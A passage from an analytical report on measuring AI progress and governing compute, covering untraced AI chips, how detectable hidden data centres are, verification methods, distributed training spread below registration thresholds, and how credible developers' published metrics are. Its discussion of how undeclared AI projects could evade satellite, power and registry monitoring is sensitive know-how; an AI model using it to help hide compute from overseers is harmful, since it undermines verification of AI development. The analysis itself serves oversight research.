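| Unaccounted for, by Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate | about 1 million |

The last step is Koopmanschap and Barten's judgement that researchers could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million chips with more effort, which would leave "on the order of a million" and put a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That would require tracing 3.5 million of the 4.5 million, or 78%. Until somebody does, the safe limit is 4.5 million. A million chips is 5% of production, so a 5% error in the production figure could double the remainder or remove it.

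Even a million missing chips would be close to the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s that Anthropic had at the end of 2025, although the missing chips may be less powerful than H100s. The missing chips almost certainly belong to many owners, most of whom have nothing to hide. A million H100s in one place would draw about 1.3 gigawatts, which would be very hard to miss.

The limit doesn't apply to an undeclared project run by a known owner. A government could use chips that a domestic cloud company had bought openly, and the table would still list them as traced. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had identified the buildings housing about three million of the chips, or 15%. At least 12.7 million chips therefore had a known owner but no known address. Epoch AI has since found many more sites, but a list of sites doesn't show what the chips are used for.

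Analysts may also look for shortages of other equipment. The report described by TIME predicted that deliveries of Chinese-made generators and transformers would slow mysteriously, and said this would be a sign that China was diverting them to its own data centres. But a worldwide boom in data-centre construction would also delay them. A delay would be better evidence of diversion if only Chinese suppliers were late and their factories had not cut production.

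### How small a data centre outsiders can find

Koopmanschap and Barten judge how easily outsiders could detect data centres of different sizes if nobody tried to hide them.

| Size in H100 equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | Detection without concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Very large cooling plant | Reliable |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly reliable |
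| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, as on many hospitals and hotels | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinctive sign from outside |

A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. The equipment at a site with a tenth of that computing capacity looks like that of many other businesses.

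The test behind the 10-megawatt boundary was small. Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that size. A program that could find half of all small sites would still miss all four one time in 16, so the result doesn't prove that small sites are undetectable. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

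All these judgements become more pessimistic if the operator actively hides the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100 equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody could fully rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000. They say they have not studied concealment in depth and that its effects are very uncertain.

Electricity records offer a separate check where the utility cooperates. Data centres draw nearly constant power day and night, while most shops and offices do not. However, cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories have a similar pattern. The number of candidates also grows quickly as sites get smaller. One estimate is that there are 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If a screening method flagged 5% of innocent sites (an invented rate), inspectors would have to check about 50 false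 alarms among 1,000 large sites and 1,500 among 30,000 smaller ones.

Outside measurements can also miss undeclared chips at a known site. TechSpot reports that Epoch AI's estimates of cooling capacity can vary by up to a factor of two depending on fan speed. An operator that declared 50,000 chips might therefore have room for many more.

Research can be done at sites much smaller than any of these. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a group trying to reach the frontier would eventually need more chips, which would make it easier to detect.

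### What inspectors, informants and spies could add

Several researchers have studied how governments could check that others are complying with an agreement to limit AI development. No such agreement exists, so most of their methods are proposals, but some could help outsiders find an undeclared project today.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of checks on projects that use thousands of chips for months. Three layers use security features in chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use. These can verify what declared chips are doing, but they can't be attached to chips that nobody has found. The other three layers, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, depend on people, and states could also use them to look for hidden data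 centres. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement because they consider them less robust.

*Whistleblowers* need no new technology, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission offers a working model for paying them. It gives people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and Scher reports that it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone who exposed a state project might also need asylum for their family. Whether anyone comes forward depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. If, hypothetically, each participant had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 92% with 500 participants and 10% with 20. The chance per person may be far lower in a police state, since Biopreparat employed thousands and still kept its secret for years.

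*Interviews* can expose inconsistent stories, though trained participants may lie successfully. Lie detectors are unreliable, but Scher thinks even a weak signal could prompt a closer look. The number of people worth interviewing may be manageable, since he estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to advance the frontier. Interviews would become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research.

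*Intelligence agencies* can work without the other country's consent, by intercepting communications or following payments for chips and staff. They have more trouble convincing others of their findings, because they often can't reveal how they got them. Scher expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because only chips and data centres leave much of a physical trace.

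*Inspections* can settle a suspicion that the other methods raise. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, and the host may not refuse. No country has ever used this right. An agreement on AI would need inspections that governments were willing to request, because operators could otherwise ignore the threat of inspection.

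### The objection from distributed training

Most of these searches could miss a training run spread over many small sites connected by the internet. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulates such a run with sites small enough to escape the strictest registration rule yet proposed. He estimates the hardware would cost less than $2 million for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, $31 million for 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶.

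The cost rises so steeply because coordinating many small sites wastes computing power. Rahman calculates that the largest of these runs would produce a model about as good as one trained efficiently at a single site with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the compute used for GPT-4. That would be far less compute than frontier models use, though better algorithms would make up some of the difference. The estimate is also uncertain at this scale, since the largest published run of this kind used about 200 times less compute than 10²⁶ FLOP.

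Rahman replies to the objection by proposing to track chips instead of looking for buildings. Spreading out the work increases the number of chips needed, so a registry that covered most of the world's chips would make such a project harder to supply. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because of distributed training. The supply chain is narrow enough to monitor because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, and three companies make the fast memory they need. A registry would be less effective for chips already sold, which owners would have to declare or inspectors would have to find.

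More sites also mean more people, payments and purchases for informants and intelligence agencies to notice, and the risk of discovery builds up over time. If the chance is 5% a month (an invented figure), it reaches 26% after six months and 71% after two years. The operator could finish sooner by using more chips, but that would raise the monthly risk. Rahman concludes that registries, whistleblowers, inspections and intelligence would together make it possible to monitor distributed training again. His reply shows that hiding a project would be harder and more expensive, but he gives no figure for how likely these measures would be to catch one.

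### What it means to find nothing

A search that finds nothing is evidence against an undeclared project only to the extent that the search would have found a real one. If a search never raises a false alarm and has a chance *d* of detecting a real project, the likelihood ratio for finding nothing is 1 − *d*. An empty search therefore cuts the odds of a project to a tenth of their previous value if *d* is 90%, but lowers them by only 5% if *d* is 5%.

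Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a country is running an undeclared project with at least 10,000 H100 equivalents. Satellite images, electricity records and informants would each have a 50% chance of revealing such a project, but none does. If the methods are independent, the chance that all three would miss a real project is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. In 1,000 such cases, 900 would have no project and 100 would have one, of which all three methods would miss an average of 12.5. The probability of a project therefore falls from 10% to 12.5 / 912.5, or 1.4%.

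The methods are probably not independent, because an operator careful enough to hide a building will also choose its staff carefully. Suppose half of all projects are careless, and each method has a 90% chance of finding them. The other half are careful, and each method has only a 10% chance of finding them. Each method still finds half of all projects, but the three together miss 0.1% of the careless ones and 73% of the careful ones, an average of 36.5%. After all three find nothing, the probability of a project falls only to 3.9%, almost three times the previous result, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from careful operators.

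If the project has only 1,000 H100 equivalents and each method has a 5% chance of finding it, all three miss it 86% of the time. Finding nothing then lowers the probability that the project exists from 10% to 8.7%. In each case, an official could truthfully announce that three separate searches had found nothing.

An analyst has to estimate the chance of detection before interpreting a search that finds nothing. One way is to run the search on sites whose locations are already known, as Clymer did, and count how many it finds. This probably overestimates the chance of detecting hidden projects, since researchers know about those sites partly because they were easy to find.

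## Using the figures and milestones that developers publish

During 2026 the leading developers published many figures about their own research, such as how often AI agents finish their researchers' tasks and how well new models predict text. Outsiders could not get most of these figures any other way. Before relying on one, an analyst should ask five questions:

- What does the figure count?
- Out of what total?
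- Who chose the sample?
- What does the publisher gain from it?
- Can an outsider check it?

The fourth question matters because a company may publish a flattering figure whether or not its research is going well, which brings the likelihood ratio close to 1. An embarrassing figure is usually better evidence.

### How often OpenAI's agents finish research tasks

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often coding agents completed OpenAI researchers' tasks on their own. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person.

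| Human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended heavily on the type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 35% of those for launching runs and 25% of those for writing code to serve models to users. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building training environments.

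According to an earlier OpenAI report, from September, an AI classifier examined the agents' sessions and judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI left out the tasks whose outcome was uncertain. In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks, if 32 succeeded, 38 failed and 30 were uncertain, the published rate would be 32 out of 70, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%.

The two reports also can't be joined into one series. OpenAI changed its method between them, and in the September data more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

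Researchers decided which tasks to give to agents, and OpenAI warns that they may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. If 10% of tasks were monitoring and 90% were serving code, October's success rates would give an average of 30%. If 40% were monitoring and 60% were serving code, the same rates would give an average of 47%, without any improvement in the agents. Changes in delegation could also hide some of the improvement, since OpenAI found that its researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time. Success rates for each type of task in both months would show which effect was larger.

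OpenAI sells coding agents, so it benefits from reporting a high success rate. It also wants governments to require every lab to report such figures, which gives it a reason to publish credible ones. Nobody outside the company can check the 46%, but the 25% for serving code is easier to believe because it makes the product look worse.

OpenAI's usage figures are less informative about progress. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September, and the heaviest-using tenth used at least $23,000. These figures measure how much work the agents attempted, valued at prices that OpenAI itself does not pay. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of chips had also grown.

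A capability index comes closer to measuring results. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI's internal index had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index since late 2024. The two use different benchmarks, so the difference may mean nothing. Even if the rates are comparable, the speed-up is only 17%, over a period in which the agents' success rates roughly doubled.

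#### The automated research intern

In September OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal, set the previous autumn, of having an "automated research intern" by that month. It defined the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

This definition does not specify a success rate, so a system that finishes only one in 20 three-day tasks "can" carry out such tasks. A failure may be put down to a task that was not well defined, and the definition allows for human direction if the system needs help. The agents met the definition while finishing 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided, and they could probably have met it if they had finished only 10%.

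Suppose there was a 95% chance that OpenAI would announce success if its agents were very useful, and a 70% chance if they were only fairly useful. The announcement would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, so it would only slightly change an analyst's estimate of how useful the agents are. OpenAI also published its definition of success in the same report as its verdict, so outsiders can't tell how it would have described a failure.

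OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. An analyst can avoid the same problem by writing down now what would count as meeting that goal. One possible test is whether agents finish at least half of 50 randomly chosen week-long research tasks without help, as judged by people outside the company. If OpenAI announces success without releasing data of this kind, the analyst should treat the announcement as weak evidence.

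### OpenAI's log-perplexity series

In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5. The figures measure only pretraining, which comes before the developer trains a model to reason or follow instructions.

To calculate log-perplexity, the developer gives the model text that was not in its training data and records the probability the model assigned to each token that came next. The loss for a token is minus the logarithm of that probability, and log-perplexity is the average loss. With natural logarithms, a model that gave two successive tokens probabilities of 50% and 25% has losses of 0.69 and 1.39, and a log-perplexity of 1.04. The last column below converts OpenAI's figures into a typical (geometric mean) probability, assuming that OpenAI also used natural logarithms.

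| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |

These differences look small, but Pachocki argues that large new abilities appeared along the way. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. He concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

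OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own private codebase. Other companies can't easily train on that code, which protects the test from leaks, but most outsiders can't repeat the measurement either. OpenAI did let Microsoft use the test, and Microsoft reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 model, according to Mowshowitz. That result does not check OpenAI's figures for its own models.

OpenAI acknowledged that publishing the series would help competitors see where it stood. This disadvantage makes the series more credible than a typical marketing figure. OpenAI also has a policy aim, since Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on log-perplexity.

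#### Seven times faster than what?

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The change is striking because, under standard scaling laws, each further doubling of compute should reduce the loss by less than the one before.

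The ratio depends heavily on the earlier period. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, and its loss was 0.08 lower. Over the next two years, the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed, except for the unusually large GPT-4.5. The slow rate of 0.022 therefore averages one early drop with a long plateau. The fall in 2026 is many times faster than the plateau but no faster than the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

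One explanation for this pattern does not involve help from AI. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI could then use the chips it had accumulated for several larger runs in quick succession. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The whole fall since GPT-4, from 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 in autumn 2026, averages about 0.04 a year, or twice METR's earlier rate.

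OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power and a smaller part to automation, though it says AI made meaningful design contributions to the newest models. Because a company promoting automated research might be expected to give automation more credit, this admission is fairly good evidence.

The forecast depends on which explanation is right. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68–0.70. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would get there in five or six months at the recent rate, or about three years at the old one. If the recent fall mainly used up a backlog, the pace should slow after a few more models.

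#### What log-perplexity leaves out

OpenAI acknowledges four limits to measuring progress by a model's loss on predicting text. Developers use different test texts and training data, so their figures are hard to compare. No one cares about predicting text for its own sake. The loss does not capture gains from post-training, including reasoning. Some of any text is unpredictable, so nobody knows how low the loss can go.

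The significance of a given fall depends on the floor, which is unknown. If the floor were 0.60, GPT-4 would have been 0.31 above it and the mathematics model 0.16 above it, so the fall would have removed about half of the avoidable error. If the floor were 0.30, the same fall would have removed only a quarter.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki's proposal in December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit when used alone. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the figures Kaplan used to show that loss and capability can diverge. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

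| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models had nearly the same loss, but reinforcement learning raised the score by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four and the second-lowest score, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. An analyst with only the loss series would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in 2024 and early 2025.

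Anyone can calculate the loss of an open-weight model, so these models can be used to estimate how much progress loss misses. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same log-perplexity, ECI still rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35–75%. The result was similar for code and web text. Ivanov doubts that the exact share carries over to closed models, but the finding suggests that about half of recent progress may not appear in a loss curve.

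According to IT之家, Kaplan also said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is less than five times the estimate for GPT-4. Outsiders can use this figure to check estimates based on Anthropic's chips.

#### Could the acceleration be a measurement artefact?

The philosopher Toby Ord, who also writes on AI trends, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of how the company took its measurements. Mowshowitz, who reports Ord's concern, doubts this explanation but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

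One possible source of error is the *tokenizer*, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI used one tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and another from GPT-4o onwards. If the new one cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict. Suppose the old tokenizer cut a text into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.91, for a total of 910. If the new one cut it into 900 tokens and the model predicted the text equally well, the total would still be 910, but the average would rise to 1.01.

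If OpenAI did not correct for the change of tokenizer, its models may have improved more between GPT-4 and GPT-4o than the graph shows. The plateau would then be partly an artifact of the new tokenizer, and the ratio of seven would be too high. But this can't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer, would remove the problem.

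The choice of text could also introduce error. If OpenAI started to include more of its own code in the training data, new models would predict the rest of its codebase better even without having seen the test files, but their loss on ordinary text would not fall by as much. OpenAI could test this by publishing the same series for ordinary text. Until it does, it's reasonable to believe that pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but not to rely on the exact figure of seven.

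### Anthropic's code output and speed tests

Anthropic's best-known productivity figure is that its engineers ship eight times as much code as before. The figure counts code that staff have merged into the company's software, a stricter measure than counting all the code an AI writes. But AI often writes longer programs than a person would, and easier coding encourages people to build things they would previously have skipped. Anthropic also benefits from reporting a high figure because it sells a coding agent, and outsiders can't see the code.

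METR's Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much merged code means coding agents alone have plausibly more than doubled how much an individual researcher gets done.

A simple model shows how an eightfold rise in code could produce a much smaller rise in research output. Suppose output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power *s*, where *s* is the importance of code compared with everything else a researcher does. If *s* is one third, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3), or twice the output. If *s* is one fifth, it gives 1.5 times the output. If half of the increase is padding and the true rise is fourfold, an *s* of one third gives 1.6 times the output. The published figure is therefore compatible with anything from a modest uplift to a large one.

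Anthropic also tests its models on fixed research problems. In one, the model must speed up a program that trains a small language model. In its November 2025 test report for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic gives an average speed-up of 16.5 times and treats a fourfold speed-up as equivalent to four to eight hours of human work. Since 16.5 is about 4 × 4, the average result might correspond to 8–16 hours of work if the second fourfold speed-up were as easy as the first, though it is usually harder.

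Every model in the test starts from the same program, which is an advantage. But the program is neglected, so it still has room for easy improvements that developers made to their main training code long ago. METR's test on the heavily optimised NanoGPT contest is probably closer to frontier work, and the best agents in that test gained about 1–1.5%.

A third kind of figure measures the research as a whole. Anthropic's test reports compare how fast its capability index is rising with how fast it rose before. Mowshowitz reports an acceleration of at least 1.5 times in the document for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in a later one for a Haiku model. This figure is much smaller than the code figure and much closer to what an outsider wants to know, but it still doesn't show what caused the acceleration. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* summarises an analysis by the economists Alex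 Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it.

### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

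Google DeepMind also reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer them or contribute. The claim that AI writes most of the code describes the same work, but the two give very different impressions of how much Google had automated when read separately.

The company chose the benchmarks in its index, and outsiders can't recalculate it. They can compare it with public scores for released Gemini models, but that comparison would miss a change that affects only unreleased models. Reporting no speed-up makes the company look less impressive to investors but also less alarming to governments, so it is hard to say whether doing so serves its interests.

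On 29 November, The News International published remarks by the Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu, who called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. His claim may be consistent with the index rising no faster than before. In an invented example, harder remaining problems would have slowed progress from 14 points a year to 10, but help from AI added four. The index would still rise by 14 points a year, and AI would account for more than a quarter of the gains.

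The article also presents AI as a reason for faster Gemini releases, but a company can release models more often without improving them faster. There may also have been a real change between October and late November. An updated index with dates would help distinguish these possibilities. An interview answer doesn't measure a defined quantity, so the October index should carry more weight, at least for the period it covers.

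### What researchers say about their own speed

Staff surveys are an easy way to estimate how much AI speeds up work, but people are poor judges of their own speed. METR showed this in a 2025 trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers believed afterwards that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but AI had increased it by 19%.

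The trial used early-2025 tools, so its result doesn't show how much AI helps today. In a follow-up that METR reported on in early 2026, programmers from the original trial seemed to finish tasks in 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited programmers in 4% less. The uncertainty intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so both included no effect.

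METR thought these estimates were probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30–50% of them said they held back some tasks for that reason. If those were the tasks on which AI helps most, the sample would contain mainly tasks on which it helps least. The new trial was therefore less reliable than the first, even though it had more participants. Randomised trials of this kind may become harder to run as AI tools become more useful.

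Companies' surveys usually have no measured times to compare with the answers. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR found that, besides the problems of sample size and wording, Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". That would hardly matter in a large survey, but results from small surveys are very uncertain even without such errors. If all 16 people surveyed answered "no", as many as 17% of all staff might still answer "yes" (95% upper confidence limit).

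METR also pointed out that Anthropic had mostly considered full automation, although AI could speed up research substantially well before that. METR still agreed that the risk from the models in question was very low, because other evidence, including its own tests, supported this.

iXBT reports that OpenAI surveyed 101 research staff about trade-offs instead of speed. The median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep advanced coding agents for three months. On a separate question, the median respondent would give up 30% of the team's computing power. If six people with agents are worth ten without them, each person's uplift is at least 10 / 6, or about 1.7.

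Asking people what they would give up may discourage the most exaggerated answers, but the respondents knew that they wouldn't actually lose their colleagues. Their answers may also reflect the inconvenience of losing a familiar tool for three months. The same staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind OpenAI's newest models, so agents seem to have helped mainly with carrying out those ideas.

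### Do company data contradict the benchmarks?

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues from the new company data that benchmark trends are badly misleading. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% time horizon of about four hours, and extrapolating to later models gives higher figures. But Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on real research work only for tasks of around 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The benchmark extrapolations are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

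Naam explains that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can grade, while real work is messy. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Naam adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

Part of the gap comes from whose working time is used to measure task length. METR times people who are new to a project, whereas a company may estimate how long its own specialists would need. Naam concedes that a specialist can be up to ten times faster. Dividing the gaps by ten would leave factors of about three and four, but specialists may have a smaller advantage on many tasks, so the remaining gaps may be larger.

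The best reply to Naam's claim about growth is that it depends on the 80% success rate. One can fit METR's curve to OpenAI's figures for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks by treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the geometric midpoints).

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's figures | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
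| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The horizon at 50% success grew almost as fast as on METR's benchmark, where it has doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023, but the horizon at 80% hardly changed. Agents became much better at long tasks, but the fitted curve also became shallower, so the estimated success rate on short tasks improved little. The 80% figures are much less certain because they come from extending the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the two groups.

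The level at 50% is also less surprising. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, about seven times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's October figures. A difference between newcomers and specialists could explain that whole gap, though the gap would be larger for later models, which would have longer benchmark horizons.

OpenAI's data therefore support Naam on how much work agents can do reliably, but not on a general slowdown. Full automation depends heavily on reliability. If an agent has an 80% chance of completing each step of a ten-step project, it will complete all ten without help only 11% of the time. OpenAI's data are a better guide than a benchmark horizon of 30 hours for deciding whether to leave an agent alone with a week's work. OpenAI could settle more of the disagreement by having its own specialists do a random sample of the delegated tasks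 and publishing how long they took.

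## Checking outside estimates against access to a developer's internal data

Outsiders who estimate AI progress have had at least one chance to check their estimates against findings from a developer's internal data. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data to find out how fast the company was improving its models and how much of that speed came from AI. METR published its conclusions on 5 November, so anyone can compare them with earlier estimates based on public evidence.

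### What METR could see

Anthropic began arranging the investigation earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating, according to the statement by Sam McCandlish that ETV Bharat printed. Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of what Anthropic provided, which included:

- benchmark scores for released and unreleased models
- figures for training compute and for the efficiency of pretraining and reinforcement learning over time
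- headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances
- internal surveys, code output and spending on AI agents
- about 15 interviews with key staff

Anthropic limited METR's access. The interviews covered a list of topics fixed in advance, which excluded the most sensitive ones, and the company withheld relevant information in a few cases. Two Anthropic researchers, who METR believes know more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration, also collected and analyzed data for METR. Their help made the work much easier, but METR partly depended on the people it was checking to learn what data existed.

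The most valuable data were the scores of three unreleased models, which METR knew only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August–September and Model 4 in September–October. All three were better than any model the public had seen. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had already noticed that the company's August risk report referred to two internal models, so attentive readers knew that such models existed, but METR could also see how well they performed.

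### Progress about twice as fast

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores link it to Epoch's public data, so a model's score on one index can't be compared with its score on the other. To measure acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines that meet at a chosen date and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

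METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, a year brings almost 23 months of progress at the earlier pace. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's models improved as much in the past year as in the two years before it. METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods and benchmark sets, and with certain models left out. Almost every version gave a result near two, according to Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours.

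Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. This range is wider than the statistical interval, presumably because it also allows for doubts about the index. METR's staff disagreed about the answer, though most of those on the project accepted that the rate had doubled.

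#### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the acceleration. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR did not think these could explain why it had lasted. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though METR considered the figure very uncertain.

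The 80% is AI's share of the extra progress, not of all the research. If Anthropic used to make one year of progress per year and now makes two, AI accounts for 0.8 of the additional year. Without AI, the company would make 1.2 years of progress per year, so AI makes its research about 1.7 times as fast (2 / 1.2).

AI's share of the work seems to have grown during the year. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it credited the gains it could identify to human research. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* reports that Anthropic had interviewed the people involved but kept the details secret. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised.

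The acceleration began in October 2025, when Claude was presumably leading almost none of the work, so at first AI could have contributed only by assisting people. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that promising directions had emerged because people "can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Such accounts are consistent with a growing role for AI but are weak evidence of how large that role is. In informal polls, staff credited the newest model with twice the productivity gain they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, but METR gave these answers very little weight.

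### What Anthropic redacted

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers can therefore see that METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but not why. METR lacked confidence in this finding because its view had changed several times as new information arrived.

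METR kept the right to publish its conclusions and to say whether they depended on redacted material. Its conclusions did depend on such material, and METR concedes in its report, reprinted by uncutnews.ch as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. Redaction had mattered much less in the spring, when METR studied the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

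Withholding evidence would mislead readers most if Anthropic had removed the evidence that pointed to a different answer. METR guarded against this by listing the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. It also seems to have had no stake in finding a large acceleration, since Mowshowitz reports that its team had not expected one. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, so it did not need Anthropic's money. It does need Anthropic's permission for any further access.

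A bigger problem is that even the people who saw the redacted evidence found it hard to interpret. Much of it had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. A second team with the same access could in good faith arrive at a different number. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should ask for the full report, which would at least let others try to interpret the evidence.

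### One jump or a faster trend

Before METR's report, the most striking public sign of acceleration at Anthropic was one model, Mythos Preview. In its test report for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line through eight of its leading models up to Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. The line rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend (5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years).

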